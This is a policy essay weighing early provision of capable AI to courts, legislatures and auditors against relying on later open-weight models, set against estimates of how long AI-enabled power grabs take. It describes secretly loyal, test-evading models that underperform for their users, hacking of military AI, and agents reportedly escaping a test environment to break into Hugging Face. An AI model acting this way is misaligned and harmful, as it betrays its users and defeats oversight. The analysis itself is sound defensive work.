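# Equipping Checking Institutions with Capable AI Before a Power Grab, or Relying on Open Models That Arrive Later

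## The danger of an AI-enabled power grab and the two ways to prepare for it

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by one person or a small group, who use AI to do the work for which earlier usurpers needed followers. It can happen by force, as in a military coup, or gradually, when a leader already in office dismantles the limits on his own power. The checking institutions are the legislatures, courts, auditors, opposition parties, news organisations, rival AI companies and allied governments that have some ability to detect a power grab, refuse to go along with it or reverse it. That ability may count for little if the people attempting the grab have much better AI than these institutions do. The question is whether the institutions must already have capable AI when the attempt begins, or can rely on the freely downloadable models that other developers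 publish some months behind the leading developer.

### Why seizing power takes so many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. On this account, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

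A power grab can involve only a small number of active plotters. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop the rest of the army from intervening. Plotters also need thousands of other people to cooperate, if only by doing nothing, so they try to make the outcome look settled before it is.

Sufficiently capable AI would weaken this dependence. Davidson and his co-authors, writing in April 2025, consider systems far more capable than those of the time. These systems would be better than the top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. The group estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A ruler with such a workforce could carry on even if his officials resigned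 and his factory workers went on strike. Researchers disagree widely about whether and when AI will reach this level, and the danger depends on it getting at least part of the way there.

Hadshar made the same point more loosely in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Launching a coup, running Amazon and invading a country all require many willing people, which limits how far a project can stray from what people will tolerate. She expects this limit to disappear. She also doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will work at AI speed. She worries less about a military coup than about a small group with the best AI deciding who the candidates are and what the public hears while elections continue.

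### Three risk factors

Forethought sorts the danger into three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to superior capabilities.

An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader without a plot. Heads of state often formally command the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow their orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials hurry to buy such robots during a confrontation with a rival power, and the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. When the two conflict, some of the robots obey the head of state. Military systems attract a lot of scrutiny, which would create pressure against this outcome. But it is hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

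A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, which someone trains into a model, to serve one person or group against the model's apparent purpose. Forethought thinks the most likely person to do this is an executive at a leading AI company. The executive could replace the company's engineers with AI systems that follow his orders, then have those systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, and an army might eventually buy one of these models. Even careful testing might miss the loyalty, because the model may have been prepared to pass the tests. In 2025, this would have been very difficult to do unnoticed. Developers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was crude and the training took a lot of technical work. Automated AI research would supply that labour without involving people who might notice. Forethought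 concedes that it is unclear whether methods for hiding loyalties or methods for detecting them will improve faster.

Exclusive access means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. It can arise between companies if training costs rise until only a handful can pay, if the first company to automate AI research pulls away from the others, or if a government merges the competitors into one project. It can also arise inside a company if executives demand an unrestricted version of a model while their staff get a limited one. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. A few months matters little when progress is slow but could matter enormously when AI is doing the research. Outsiders might not know about the gap, because in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do.

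A year later, in 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, treats Mythos as the first model to make one of Forethought's routes, hacking military systems, look like a near-term threat. That seems half right to me, because the route also requires armies to have widely deployed autonomous weapons, and a better hacking model does not change whether they have.

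### What wider access to AI can and cannot fix

Giving more people good AI makes access to it less exclusive, almost by definition. If every party, court and rival company had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because the others could keep it in check. But if two institutions have the same model and one has the computing power to run a million copies while the other can run only a hundred, the first keeps most of its advantage.

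Capable AI helps checking institutions indirectly against secret loyalties. An auditor with weak AI is unlikely to find something that a much stronger system has hidden, so better tools improve the odds. But the auditor also needs access to the suspect model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it, which better tools do not provide. If the institutions get their AI from the company that planted the loyalty, the system may underperform for them and give them bad advice. Forethought lists this among the ways the risk factors reinforce one another, and it is a reason to use AI from more than one developer.

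Wider access to capable AI helps least against an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A robot that takes orders only from the president will keep doing so even if the supreme court has very capable AI. But before legislators approve the money for such robots, AI can help them notice that the procurement contract allows this. After deployment, it is mostly too late for them to prevent it by withholding funds.

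### Closed, hosted and open-weight models

An AI model of this kind consists largely of its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Open-source is a stricter standard that also covers the training data and code, as the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains. The difference matters for detecting secret loyalties. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

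A hosted model runs on someone else's computers, and the user sends requests to it over a network. Most people use closed models in hosted form, but a model can be hosted without being closed, or closed without being hosted. A cloud company can host an open-weight model for customers who lack the hardware, and a developer can keep a closed model for internal use only. Hrant Kostanyan, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), compares the choice between hosted access and open weights to renting or owning, and reports that three providers supply roughly 88% of the hosted AI that US enterprises use in production.

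The company that hosts a closed model can patch it, monitor its users and switch it off. These powers are the main safety argument for keeping models closed, but they should also worry a parliament that relies on one, because a company under pressure from the government, or itself party to a power grab, could cut the parliament off. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an open model, but the parliament must still be able to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) describes an open-weight model that needs so much computing power that many researchers cannot use it.

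### Who would use it, and for what

Each kind of checking institution has its own way to limit power, and AI would help it act sooner or with better information. The uses below are illustrations.

| Institution | A use of capable AI against a power grab |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Read every military AI contract and find which systems answer to one person, before voting the funds |
| Court | Test the legal argument for an emergency decree within hours, when the executive's AI has produced thousands of pages in its support |
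| Auditor | Search a model's training data and code for signs of a secret loyalty |
| Opposition party | Find a pattern of selective prosecution across many separate cases |
| News organisation | Trace undisclosed deals between officials and AI companies |
| Rival AI company | Run its own models as monitors beside the leader's models in sensitive posts |
| Allied government | Check the evidence when a leader blames a cyberattack on a foreign power in order to claim emergency powers |

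All of these checks still depend on people. A ruling matters if officers and officials obey it, and a newspaper story matters if somebody acts on it. Once obedient machines have taken over the jobs where a person's refusal could stop a power grab, helping a court rule faster no longer makes a difference.

### The case for equipping institutions first

Prepositioning means giving checking institutions capable AI, and the people and hardware to use it, before any power grab begins. The main argument for it is that a defence is useless if it arrives after the new ruler has secured control, because he can dissolve the legislature, close the newspapers and seize the data centres needed to run the model. By then he may also have replaced even his own supporters with machines, which could make him impossible to remove. Preparing early may prove unnecessary, wasting money and creating some risk of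 misuse, but preparing too late may mean losing the state.

Equipping checking institutions early could also deter a power grab, regardless of how fast the grab would go. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would try only if they found themselves with an easy chance. Opponents who are visibly well equipped beforehand take that chance away. A model that arrives later cannot deter anyone in this way, however good it is.

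In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) argues that restricting access to advanced AI for safety reasons contributes to another danger, the concentration of power. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he says restricting access leaves a handful of private companies to decide who may work with the most capable models in existence.

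### The case for relying on later open models

Later diffusion means relying on open-weight models that match the leading models' current abilities after a delay. That delay has been short, a little over four months by Mozilla's estimate and about six by Scott Alexander's in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If a power grab takes years, as the dismantling of a democracy from within often does, institutions could adopt several generations of open models before it is complete. They would need no special arrangement with any company, nobody would have to choose which institutions deserved protection, and no one could take the models back.

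Releasing open models early can also harm people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, points out that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that a developer cannot withdraw the weights after release. He also does not accept that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he fears it could favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to organise. Delaying open release gives people some months to learn what a model can do, and to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit, before criminals have it. Amodei does not want a ban on open weights, but he calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

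Alexander is also content to wait, but his rule favors preparing in this case. He holds that governments react to disasters far more readily than they prepare for them, so campaigners should press for action in advance only where waiting for the first shock would be too late. He thinks governments can wait to respond to criminal hacking, because the early attacks would do limited damage and provoke a response, but not to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. He does not discuss human usurpers, but a competent one would hide his intentions too. A sudden coup therefore calls for preparation, though a slow erosion of checks, with its many visible steps, perhaps does not.

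Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian government that trains a superior model in secret and gives it only to its army and security services. This is another weak point, because the usual estimates of the gap don't cover a model that is never released. They compare open models only with closed models that the public can already use.

An incident in the summer of 2026 offers some support for both approaches. AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. According to Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j cited in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. Open models were available when the defenders needed them, as the case for relying on later diffusion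 predicts, but the defenders had to use them because nobody had arranged anything better in advance. Rathle's account is second-hand, and the experience of a company full of AI engineers is a poor guide to how a parliament would fare.

### Early access does not have to mean open weights

Prepositioning determines when institutions get capable AI but not how they get it, so the choice between prepositioning and later diffusion is separate from the choice to support or oppose open weights. A developer could publish a frontier model's weights for everyone, give them only to named institutions, or keep them and give the institutions a legal right to use a model that it hosts. The second option is close to an idea in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, in which only verified users would receive some models, for approved purposes.

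Forethought favours early access but opposes making every capability public. It thinks the worst arrangement is for a single actor to hold a dangerous capability, and it would have several trusted bodies share the most dangerous ones under mutual supervision. People can also support open weights for reasons that have little to do with preventing a power grab. Much of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that over a hundred companies signed that July, concerns cost, competition and freedom from dependence on one supplier, although it also names the concentration of advanced AI in a few closed models as a risk.

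Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, restricted early access to Mythos under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* welcomes the precedent but objects that one private company decided, by its own criteria, who was important enough to get this help defending themselves. The objection is stronger when the institutions that need AI include those that are meant to check AI companies.

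A legislature with a budget, or a developer with a model to release, therefore has to start by estimating consolidation time, the time from the start of a power grab until nobody can reverse it, because a defence has to work within that time. Next, it has to estimate when an institution could have a comparable open model in working use, which is later than the date the model appears. Comparing the two shows whether waiting is an option. If it isn't, someone must choose which institutions get which capabilities, and whether they get weights or hosted access, and then ask whether that access would last through a crisis in which the host is under pressure or is itself the danger. The harm from misuse comes last because it depends on those choices, and if it is high enough, it is a reason to go back and choose a narrower form of access.

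## Estimating how long a power grab would take

It is hard to say when a power grab begins or ends. A general who seizes the presidential palace in a day has spent months sounding out fellow officers, and an executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model may wait years for an army to buy it. Both power grabs would look very short if measured from when the public notices, so estimates of consolidation time have to start from the first deliberate step. They should also include how much of that period outsiders could see, because institutions can't respond to a power grab they haven't noticed.

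Some countries have recovered from coups and slides into autocracy years later, so the last chance to reverse a power grab can come long after the new ruler takes over. But if he already commands enough obedient machines to defeat anyone who might resist, the last chance to stop him comes before he takes over.

One workable method is to split a route to power into stages, estimate how long each takes, and add up the stages that must happen in sequence. In an invented example, a secret arms build-up takes 24 months to design the weapons, 18 to build the factories and 6 to produce enough weapons, or 48 months in total. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls to about 26 months. Instant design would save only another 2.4 months, whereas building the factories twice as fast would save nine. Once AI has sped up the intellectual work, the duration depends mostly on the stages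 that AI can't shorten, which differ from route to route.

### Conventional military coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of state by unconstitutional means. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and about half of all attempts since 1950 have failed.

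Under that rule, every failed coup failed within a week, so a week is a reasonable guess for how long the open part of a coup lasts. It is only a guess, because the researchers chose seven days as a cut-off for counting. A list of successes and failures can't show whether a typical seizure took six hours or four days, or how many coups counted as successful collapsed in the second week.

The open part of a military power grab comes after a much longer period of secret preparation. Recruitment is probably the slowest stage, because plotters have to approach officers one by one and each approach risks exposure. Outsiders see little of this beyond rumours and unusual troop movements. The plotters then seize a few key sites. Officers who believe the plotters have already won have a reason to stay in barracks, and their inaction lets the plotters win.

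AI could greatly shorten the time needed to recruit support for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened. Recruitment that would have taken months of quiet conversations then takes only as long as breaking into one system. This works only if the army relies heavily on a single adviser, since officers with a second source of advice could check what they were told.

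A coup that survives its first week can last for years without being permanent. Thailand's 2014 coup led to five years of military dictatorship, and the 2019 elections restored only limited competition. But rulers in such cases still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so these cases are a poor guide to how long a ruler who has replaced such people with machines would last.

### Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power

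Gradual power grabs are better documented, because researchers score democracies every year. The largest effort is V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that combines ratings from thousands of country experts. In a January 2025 policy brief, its researchers Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg looked at democracies that had begun to backslide since 1994. In 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome, democracy broke down, meaning the country became an autocracy, possibly one that still held elections.

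Democracy returned in 54% of the cases where it broke down in the last 30 years. In countries that recovered, the decline stopped within about four years on average and turned around within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country regained its earlier level of democracy after a decline lasting more than ten years, and Nord and Lindberg call reversal after that point "close to impossible".

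The four and six years are averages over countries that recovered, so they don't give the odds of recovery in year seven. The ten-year line is also less certain than it looks. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists Bolivia among the countries that restored democracy after a breakdown, and reports that Zambia, which the earlier brief had presented as a recovery, has slipped back into autocracy. A decade is still the best available marker for when reversal becomes unlikely, but it should not be treated as a deadline.

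Some elected leaders move much faster. Patrice Talon won a reasonably free election in Benin in 2016. Democratic decline began there in 2018, and democracy had broken down by 2019. Nord and colleagues report that the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. They find that a decline of that size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, eight in Serbia under Aleksandar Vučić, and about ten in India under Narendra Modi and in Türkiye under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. These figures show how fast democracy declined, not how long it takes until nobody can reverse the decline. A country can fall quickly on the index while its voters can still change the government. V-Dem's experts re-score elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure for the United States still includes the free and fair vote of 2024.

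Walz, in *Disruption or Erosion?* (2023), warns against assuming that democracies now always die slowly. Of the 94 episodes of democratic decline he examined since 1900, 69 lasted five years or less. Five years is roughly one electoral term, and Walz suggests this matters because a leader who wants to stay in power can either change the rules abruptly, before the next fair election can remove him, or move slowly enough that voters never quite identify a moment to resist. More than half of the shorter episodes that ended in regime change have happened since 1989. However, the shorter episodes include military coups, and 15 of the 94 episodes were still under way, so the figure of 69 cannot be used to estimate how quickly elected leaders succeed.

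Leaders who take the gradual route usually attack the press and civil society first and hardest. They also weaken courts, parliamentary oversight and fair elections, and often try to change the constitution. Outsiders can see nearly all of this, but they don't agree that it adds up to a power grab, because each step has a legal justification. The political calendar usually causes the longest delay, since the leader must win or rig the next election, wait for court seats to open, and gather the votes for constitutional change.

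Cheap AI labour would speed up some of this work. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and Forethought points out that AI could let a leader use all of them, for instance to prosecute opponents selectively. The leader could also replace officials who might refuse, including those who run elections. These uses of AI would not change the date of an election, but in Forethought's scenario of an executive coup, the leader gets around the calendar by staging a cyberattack, blaming a foreign power and invoking emergency powers. The evidence from Benin suggests that this route can take as little as a year or two even without AI, so that should be the lower end of any estimate for it.

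Early resistance matters because some institutions quickly lose the ability to resist. Research cited by Nord and Lindberg found that legislatures can do very little to halt a decline once it has begun. Independent courts do better, and independent electoral bodies and fair elections played a part in almost half of the reversals between 2000 and 2023.

### Power grabs that use military AI

There are no past cases of power grabs that relied on autonomous weapons. Forethought describes four routes to one, and three of them (a flawed command structure, a secret loyalty and hacking) require the armed forces to have already deployed these weapons widely. Wide deployment, the slowest stage of those three routes, is therefore something the state does itself, for defence, before the usurper needs to do anything visible.

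With a flawed command structure, the path to a power grab has five stages: someone decides whose orders the weapons will obey, the weapons are trained to follow that rule, the state buys them, it deploys them, and the leader gives an illegal order. Buying and deploying the weapons would normally take years, and legislators and journalists could see much of this in budgets, contracts and tests, though they might not recognise it as a threat. The leader need not have planned any of this. If he first thinks of using the weapons against parliament during a crisis, the power grab begins then and could be over within days. Reversal becomes unlikely once the obedient weapons can defeat the units that would refuse the order, which may happen before the leader has thought of a coup.

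A power grab that relies on an AI's secret loyalty takes longer, and outsiders see less of it. The loyalty has to pass through several generations of an AI company's models, then through the army's tests and purchasing. Automated AI research could shorten the part inside the company, but an army would still take a year or several to buy and deploy the product. An auditor with full access to the training data and code might find traces at any point in that time. To everyone else, the power grab would seem to begin and end within hours. Widespread deployment is the practical point of no return, because after that the person the AI secretly serves can choose when to seize power.

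An attacker could also hack military AI systems instead of planting loyalties in them. He would need cyber capabilities far ahead of everyone else's, and would have to find weaknesses in many different systems and keep his access hidden until he could use all the systems at once. In Forethought's version, a president disables some of the army's AI systems, uses the rest to impose martial law, and dissolves the legislature. Finding the weaknesses is the longest stage and could take weeks or months. It would take less time if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons in a hurry, since they would share software and therefore flaws, and more time if the army bought from several developers. Defenders might notice intrusions during this stage. Once the attack began, they would have hours or perhaps days to switch off the hijacked systems or patch them. If the attacker had locked them out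 and detained the people who could organise resistance, they would have few options left.

The fourth route is to build a private force, which doesn't depend on what the army has bought. Today that takes many people and a long time, so a government would notice and stop it. AI could do the design work, and robots could do the manufacturing without any worker who might report it. The slow part is building the industrial base. In Forethought's scenario, this is done legally. A company that has automated its own research raises trillions of dollars, builds factories and general-purpose robots as an ordinary business, and makes drones only when the government tries to break it up. Outsiders could see the factories for years without knowing what they were for. The switch from civilian goods to weapons might take weeks or months, and reversal becomes unlikely once the drones can protect the factories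 that make them. A plotter without such a business would have to build the industrial base first, which takes longer and is harder to explain away.

### What automated research would speed up, and what it would not

Much of the worry that a power grab could happen very quickly comes from the possibility of AI doing AI research. If AI systems could replace the researchers who improve them, each software improvement would make them better at finding the next, possibly without any new chips. Forethought expects that a single project could then put more intellectual labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

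*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), gives the general argument. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Developers use about 4.5 times more computing power each year to train leading models, the amount needed for a given result falls about threefold, and improvements made after the main training add perhaps another factor of three. Together these make AI's total intellectual labour grow more than 500 times faster than humans'. Once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort would suddenly start growing at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably happen in less than ten years.

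This conclusion holds only if AI can stand in for human researchers, not just help them, and if trends in computing and software continue up to and beyond that point. The input figures are also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth in training compute between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times, and the factor of three for later improvements is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Above all, the argument is about research effort, and a power grab also requires things that research alone cannot supply.

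MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and anything researchers can simulate would speed up most, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would lag. In a power grab, finding software flaws, planning a campaign, drafting decrees and designing a drone could all become much faster. But a factory would still need land, electricity and machine tools, and an army would still have to test what it buys and train people to work alongside it. Robots could help with construction, but someone has to build them first. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run today and might cost less than $1 after manufacturers scale up production, but scaling up takes time.

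Human institutions would not speed up either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Fixed schedules like these slow a leader who needs parliament and the courts to go along with him, but they slow parliament and the courts at least as much when they have to respond to someone who ignores the schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everybody is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. In that world, a court would have less than twelve waking hours to respond to a week-long coup.

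### Whether the acceleration has begun

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) offers a test of whether AI research has started to speed itself up, so that progress gets faster even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the previous one. The acceleration sustains itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. If they multiply to less than 1, progress with constant inputs gradually slows, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, have needed ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace.

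A rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI researchers at least 15% more productive. Gains reported for engineers at AI companies suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be. If a company hired enough people to raise its research effort by 10%, the better models that resulted would eventually add about 6% more, then 3.6%, and so on, until the total gain leveled off near 25%.

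The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation needs data on how much computing power AI companies use to run models as researchers, which the companies do not publish. The calibration also leaves out the revenue from better models that companies spend on more chips, which would push toward acceleration, though more slowly.

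Crossing the threshold would not shorten every route equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter across the economy, and AI could advance quickly on the narrow ones alone. They expect the fastest gains in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics. Hacking is similar, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but nobody can quickly test a strategy for capturing a supreme court. So if research accelerates, the time needed to hack an army would probably fall first. The acceleration might also be brief, ending when it reaches a part of AI development that AI cannot improve. Even a few months of it could be enough for someone who needs only one decisive advantage.

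*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for institutions not to wait for visible acceleration before shortening their estimates. It describes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics, which compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with the rising difficulty of further progress. When the number is above 1, improvements build on each other from one development cycle to the next. In this model, a system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number stays below 1. Headline gains on AI tests are therefore a poor warning sign. Data on the feedback itself would be a better one, but AI companies hold most of it.

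### Durations by route

How long a power grab takes depends on the route, but people in this debate commonly use one duration for every route. Someone thinking of Hungary picks ten years and feels safe, while someone thinking of a drone army picks a day and concludes that only preparation can help. Each may be right about their own case, but an average of the two would be far too long for a coup and too short for most backsliding.

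The ranges below assume that AI is much faster than people at planning, design and hacking, but that factories, armies and elections still run at close to their present speed. Confidence is highest where researchers have counted past cases. The durations for the military AI routes are judgements about stages nobody has yet gone through, and could be too long or too short by a large factor.

| Route | From the first step until reversal is unlikely | What outsiders could see | Slowest stage | Confidence |
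|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking military AI | Weeks to months, after the army has deployed it | Possible traces of intrusion, then an open seizure lasting hours or days | Finding and keeping access to many systems | Low |
| Flawed command structure | Days if the leader exploits weapons already in service; years if he plans the purchase | Contracts and tests for years, then an open seizure lasting hours or days | Procurement and deployment | Low |
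| Secret loyalty | One to several years | Almost nothing before an open seizure lasting hours or days | Waiting for the army to deploy the system | Low |
| Secret build-up of weapons | Weeks to months for a company that already has robot factories; one to five years otherwise | Factories, perhaps for years, but the weapons only for days or weeks | Building the factories | Low |
| Conventional military coup | Months, nearly all of it hidden recruitment | About a week | Recruiting officers | Medium for the open week, low for the preparation |
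| Gradual removal of checks | One to ten years | Nearly everything, though not its purpose | Elections, court appointments and constitutional change | Medium |

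## Estimating when defenders could be using a comparable open model

An institution that relies on open models has to wait through three periods before it can use capabilities the leading developer already has. The first is the internal lead, the time between a developer using a capability itself and outsiders being able to use it. The second is the open-weight lag, the time from a closed model's public release until an open-weight model matches it. The third is fielding time, which the institution needs to put the downloaded model to work. Most of the debate is about the open-weight lag because researchers can measure it from published test scores, and people often quote it as if it were the whole wait.

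### Internal lead

Outsiders learn about the internal lead mostly from what developers choose to tell them. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which said the company had spent "the past few weeks" using the model to find thousands of unknown flaws in software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's lead over the first outside users was therefore longer than those few weeks, because the model must have existed before Anthropic put it to work.

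The answer also depends on which outsiders count. Only about fifty organisations got Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. For a court or newspaper outside the project, the internal lead on that model never ended, and they could only wait for another developer to build something similar. One to six months is a reasonable range for the internal lead on models that do reach the public, but the upper end is a guess, and someone who wanted to use a model to seize power would have a strong reason to hide it for longer.

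Open-weight developers also have their newest models for a short time before anyone else can download them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, offered its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai, another Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. An institution that wants to run the model itself should count the wait to the day it can download the weights.

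### The lag on general ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the best models by an average of four months since January 2026. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published the estimate in May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time between the two dates.

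The estimated lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better." Index scores are estimates, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the test results. They count an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can qualify. When they required the open model's own score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

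For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely, so they may count as equals under the looser rule, which would give a shorter lag. An institution facing a better-equipped opponent needs a model that does match, so six months is the better figure for planning.

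Even six months may be too short an estimate. Edwards and Emberson point out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often rent Chinese models from third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded version.

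An average over many skills also hides large differences between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. The index covers only models with enough public test results, so it misses any model that a company keeps for its own use.

### The lag on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, the skill behind one of the faster routes to power. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models whose release dates are known. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. The second is cyber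 ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The range reported in most detail, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. That estimate understates V4-Pro's lag on the range, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders in hacking. So the lag depends on which open model an institution can get and whether it needs help with single tasks or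 long operations.

AISI trusts the range results less, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or lack of long-term planning. The ranges also have no active defenders. The testers did not try to get the most out of the open models, which probably makes the measured lag slightly too long. They warn that a lag measured on models from before April 2026 does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that month. They measure from release dates, so the internal lead adds to the lag.

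### Mythos Preview's hacking ability, from Anthropic to open weights

Mythos Preview can be used to check these estimates against a single capability. AISI tested it in April, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

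Other closed models soon caught up. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available on 23 April. By late July, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had reported in a joint assessment with AISI that four publicly released closed models had completed the range. Customers could not necessarily have done the same, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that limit such use in the public versions.

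Open models took longer, as their results on The Last Ones show.

| Model | Weights | Outside access from | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed, selected partners only | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
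| Best US models in the July comparison | Closed | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was nearly six months older, and well short of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The hardest and most serious result is making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

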